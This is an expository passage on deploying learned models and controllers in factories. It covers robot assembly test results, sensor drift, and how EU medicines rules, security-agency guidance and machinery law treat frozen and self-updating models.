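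After the run, Kim and colleagues changed the program so that the success signal must persist for half a second. They also added detectors for seven other problems, including missing cables and poor lighting. In later tests with deliberate faults, these detectors found most types of problem in 97 to 100% of cases. The lowest rate was 78%, for failed solder joints, the fault most closely related to gradual wear because a worn soldering tip can cause it. No solder joints failed during the five-hour run.

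Excluding safety pauses, the robot averaged 159 seconds per motor and experienced workers averaged 141. The robot's times varied less, because workers occasionally needed more than three minutes to correct a mistake. The robot also slowed down or stopped whenever somebody came close. Including these delays, it took 5 hours 10 minutes in total, or 172 seconds per motor. A worker who takes a ten-minute break every hour averages about 169 seconds, so the two are almost equally fast over a shift. The main gain is that the operator can do other work while the robot runs. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would raise the output of the whole motor production process by about 5%.

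A five-hour test can reveal frequent mistakes, such as cables that catch on a hole, but it is too short for a joint to wear noticeably or for the season to change. A camera mount that shifts by 0.01 mm a day would have moved about 0.002 mm during the test, but would move 0.3 mm in a month, as much as the smallest clearance. A longer run would show whether the networks correct for such a shift or place every cable slightly off centre.

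### How much a trouble-free run can prove

A year without a serious problem leaves a lot of uncertainty about rare failures. If serious problems occur at random, and none occurs in a year at one plant, the 95% upper bound on their true rate is about three a year. Ten similar plants without a serious problem for a year would lower it to 0.3 a year per plant. But companies choose which projects to announce and have little reason to publicise a controller they switched off, so the announced plants are unlikely to be typical.

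Drift is a different problem because it isn't random in this sense. The same gauge may drift in the same direction every year, and a plant that recalibrates it each spring won't find out what would have happened by autumn without the recalibration. A trouble-free year is evidence about the controller and the maintenance schedule together, so another plant that buys the same controller but calibrates its sensors half as often can't assume the same result.

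Plants could learn more from records that many of them already keep. When technicians recalibrate a sensor, they can note how far it had drifted. Engineers can then check whether the controller's actions, the energy use and the laboratory results shifted over the same period. If a level gauge turned out to be 1% off after six months, for example, they could compare steam use and purity just before and just after the correction, on days with similar weather and production. Plants could also log every time an operator stopped the controller, and why, because a chart of successful operation leaves those cases out.

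## What regulators and security agencies ask for

Medicines inspectors, security agencies and European lawmakers have written rules or advice that affect learned models in production. These texts are evidence of what experienced people expect from a careful plant. They contain no measurements of how well the requirements work, so a rule that plants must monitor drift doesn't show that plants can detect it.

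The medicines rules protect patients and product quality, the machinery rules mainly protect people near a machine, and the security agencies want essential services to stay safe and available. A controller that slowly moves a product off target could break the medicines rules without breaking the machinery rules.

### A draft rule for medicine makers

Medicine makers in the European Union must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. In July 2025 the European Commission began consulting on Annex 22, a new part of these rules that covers AI. According to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the annex with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates.

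PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only frozen models with deterministic output, which always give the same output for the same input. Models that keep learning during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and neither should models with a random element, including generative AI. For example, an assistant that starts from random numbers to suggest moulding settings would not meet the requirement for deterministic output.

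Under the draft, a plant can introduce a retrained model as a controlled change after assessing its impact and doing any necessary retests, according to Scilife, a software vendor. The draft excludes models that change their own parameters while they run. A virtual metrology model that adds a running correction for each etching chamber would therefore probably not qualify, even if its main part stays fixed. A hand-programmed EWMA rule appears to fall outside the annex, which covers only models that get their function through training. A medicine maker could therefore apparently use such a rule to adjust a process after every batch, but not a network that keeps learning while it runs.

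Before a model goes into service, an expert on the process has to describe the inputs the model will receive, including "all common and rare variations". The plant then tests the model on data its developers have never used, and the model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If the plant has damp summers, the test data should include readings from them.

Once the model is running, the plant must keep it, the system around it and the whole process under change control. For any change to these, or to a physical object that the model takes as input, the plant must document the change, consider whether to retest the model, and justify any decision not to. It must also check the model's performance regularly to catch problems such as deteriorating lighting, and use defined drift metrics to monitor whether the inputs still lie within the tested range. The draft names no metric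 or alarm threshold, so a plant could presumably comply even with a Shewhart chart, which is slow to detect small shifts.

Many of the draft's examples concern classification models, and some clauses fit a controller poorly. For example, the inspectors suggest that a model could report "undecided" when it has low confidence in a result. This can work for a camera that inspects tablets, because a person can check the doubtful ones, but a valve needs a position at every moment, so its controller needs a fallback instead.

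Plants may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but then they have to monitor that person's performance like any other manual process. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of production incidents, with its quality team approving every rating. The tool was trained on data from a site that makes sterile products, but a packaging site used it too. Because the packaging site's reports lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated all of that site's incidents low or medium, including some that were high risk. Each rating looked plausible, and the reviewers only noticed the error when they compared several months of ratings by site. This is one consultant's anecdote, but operators who approve recommended set points have the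 same difficulty, because they see one output at a time and have little to compare it with.

### The reopened question of adaptive models

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). ISPE, an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, objects in its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* that the draft appears to classify AI applications in a binary way and may not be truly risk-based.

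EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in a closed session on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions, including how Annex 22 could accommodate adaptive models, how plants should validate them, and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight is enough. EMA also asked how guardrails can remain effective when a model changes through updates, retraining or drift.

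Many of the other questions concern generative AI, such as how to prevent a model from fabricating data. The answers may not help much with a self-updating soft sensor that learns from a miscalibrated analyser, because the soft sensor's wrong estimates can all look reasonable.

Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, described the possible change a month before the workshop, in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). The drafters would decide whether to assess a model by its impact on quality and patients and by how a plant can reduce the risk, rather than by whether it is deterministic or probabilistic.

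The workshop did not amend the draft, and Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the Commission a final text. A company planning a self-updating controller for a critical step can't yet know whether the final rule will allow it.

### Nine agencies on AI in operational technology

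Operational technology means programmable systems that interact with the physical world, such as industrial control systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Nine agencies in seven countries published it on 3 December 2025, among them the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the British and German cybersecurity authorities.

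The agencies describe model drift as a loss of accuracy over time, when a model receives data that its training data didn't represent. They add that changes to the production process can affect performance. This description covers a new batch of material or a worn machine, but it doesn't distinguish changes in the process from changes in the sensor.

The fourth principle of the guidance covers oversight and failsafes. Operators should list every AI component and everything that relies on one, log the inputs and outputs, and define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour. They can then tell when to do maintenance or restore a backup. Restoring a backup can undo a bad model update, but it doesn't fix physical wear such as a worn valve.

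CISA and its partners say that an AI system's recommendations can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes, but they urge caution when the system controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state as triggers for bringing in a person. Alternative sensors are the most useful of these for slow drift, since a second thermometer can reveal an error that the controller masks.

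The agencies also want operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of real faults. Suppose a real fault is present in one shift out of 500, and a detector catches 90% of real faults but also raises an alarm in 1% of normal shifts. Only about 15% of its alarms are then real. An operator who doesn't know this may conclude after a few false alarms that the detector is broken.

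To detect drift, the agencies recommend setting safe operating bounds for each device and moving from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection as the plant gains experience. In their example, operators use statistical process control to chart a maintenance model's predictions and look for outliers. That model can read plant data but can't change anything, so the example doesn't cover a controller that keeps its own readings on target, where drift is harder to detect. The agencies also recommend regular reviews with vendors and operators, and tools that explain a model's decisions, although they consider it an open question whether such tools are adequate for operational technology.

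An AI system's failure should not disrupt critical operations. The agencies ask operators to update their safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways of failing and how to bypass or replace the AI. They also recommend thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and warn that staff may lose the manual skills this would require.

A fallback protects better against a faulty neural network than against a faulty sensor. Slow sensor drift is unlikely to cross any threshold, and even if the plant did switch to an ordinary PID controller, that controller would use the same faulty reading.

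### Self-evolving safety functions in machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A network that stops a robot when somebody comes close performs a safety function, but one that adjusts a steam valve to save energy normally doesn't. The regulation's special rules for machine learning therefore probably don't apply to most controllers plants use to raise yield.

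Manufacturers of six categories of machinery must have an independent body assess whether the product complies. The European Parliament lists two that involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. A category is listed if it presents a serious potential risk and meets one further condition, such as a lack of standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. A category can therefore be listed without any past accidents.

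The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A network that keeps learning in service should qualify on any reading, but it is less clear whether one fully trained before delivery does. A physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan counts as a substantial modification if it creates a hazard or increases a risk and makes certain new protective measures necessary. A manufacturer can plan for retraining from the start, but an operator who retrains a safety function independently might be making a substantial modification. Wear can also increase a risk, but it hardly fits the definition because it isn't a deliberate change.

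The requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would also have applied directly to such machines. Supporters of an exemption argued that this would duplicate existing safety law and hinder innovation, according to the law firm Freshfields. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, granted a version of this exemption. The Commission must now write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) adds that these requirements must reflect the AI Act's main duties, including risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

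The first date in the table comes from EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency, and the others from the European Parliament and SRD Rechtsanwälte.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including independent assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI safety components under other EU product laws; new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

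Independent bodies may have to assess self-evolving safety functions for about a year and a half before the AI-specific requirements apply. Harmonised standards would help, because a manufacturer who follows one can presume that the product meets the law. However, after the July 2026 change, the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP wrote that no harmonised machinery standards on AI were available yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards that cover the relevant requirements.

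The nine security agencies see a similar gap. The established functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical and programmable systems that must work correctly to keep people safe. The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of industrial environments, and that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing.

### Arguments for locked models and for adaptation

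The argument for a locked model is that a test result applies only to the version tested. If the parameters change the next day, the plant is running a version that nobody has checked. In its workshop questions, EMA singles out areas with "low detectability of deficiencies" and a high impact on patients. Deficiencies can be hard to detect in tablets, for example, because one with slightly too little active ingredient looks like any other.

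Testing every version can also take longer than the interval between updates. A plant that makes ten batches a day would need a month to produce the roughly 300 violation-free batches that confirm a violation rate below 1%. If it retrained every week, it could never finish testing one version before the next was ready. The problem is smaller for a model that only inspects or estimates, because engineers can run each new version on stored data. Stored data are less useful for testing a controller, because a new version would have taken different actions and so produced different data.

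Supporters of adaptation want the rules to depend on what a model does. Cuddy summarises the comments on the draft as a call for an approach based on risk and use rather than the type of technology. By that reasoning, a self-updating model whose errors all show up in a quick product test might be safer than a frozen model whose errors nobody can see. The security agencies advise operators to keep refining models with new plant data, which should make the models more precise and reduce both false alarms and missed faults. The wafer-etching records support this, although models that learned from wrong measurements got worse.

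The security agencies recommend validating models in simulation before deployment, and the inspectors' draft annex allows retraining as a controlled change, so their positions are fairly close. A model that updates itself in service, without a test before each change takes effect, is a harder case. Its acceptability should depend largely on whether the plant has an independent measurement that would reveal a bad update in time. A factory that measures each product within minutes may have one, but a plant that gets one laboratory result a day could make a lot of bad product before it detects the problem.

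### What keeps changing around a frozen model

A frozen model responds the same way to the same inputs, but the air still gets damper, the joints wear and the thermometers drift, so a response that was right in spring can be wrong in August. The inspectors allowed for this by extending change control to the whole process. But change control only starts when somebody knows about a change, so it misses small variations that nobody has noticed.

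The table applies the draft's controls to a dryer for tablet granules. A frozen neural network with integral action sets the heater, and no sensor measures the humidity of the air.

| Change | Change control | Metrics for input drift | Performance monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier of granules | Applies, because somebody decides on it | May reveal it | Reveals it if the product suffers |
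| Worn heater | Not triggered by gradual wear | Reveal it only if they include the heater command | Reveals little while the network compensates |
| Thermometer drifting low | Not triggered | Reveal little, because the reading stays on target | Needs a second thermometer or product samples |
| Damper air | Not triggered | Reveal little or nothing | Needs product samples |

A plant could therefore keep its model locked, document every deliberate change and chart every input, and still make granules that are too moist. The draft calls for regular performance monitoring but sets no interval, so how long such a fault can last depends on how often the plant measures moisture in the product itself.
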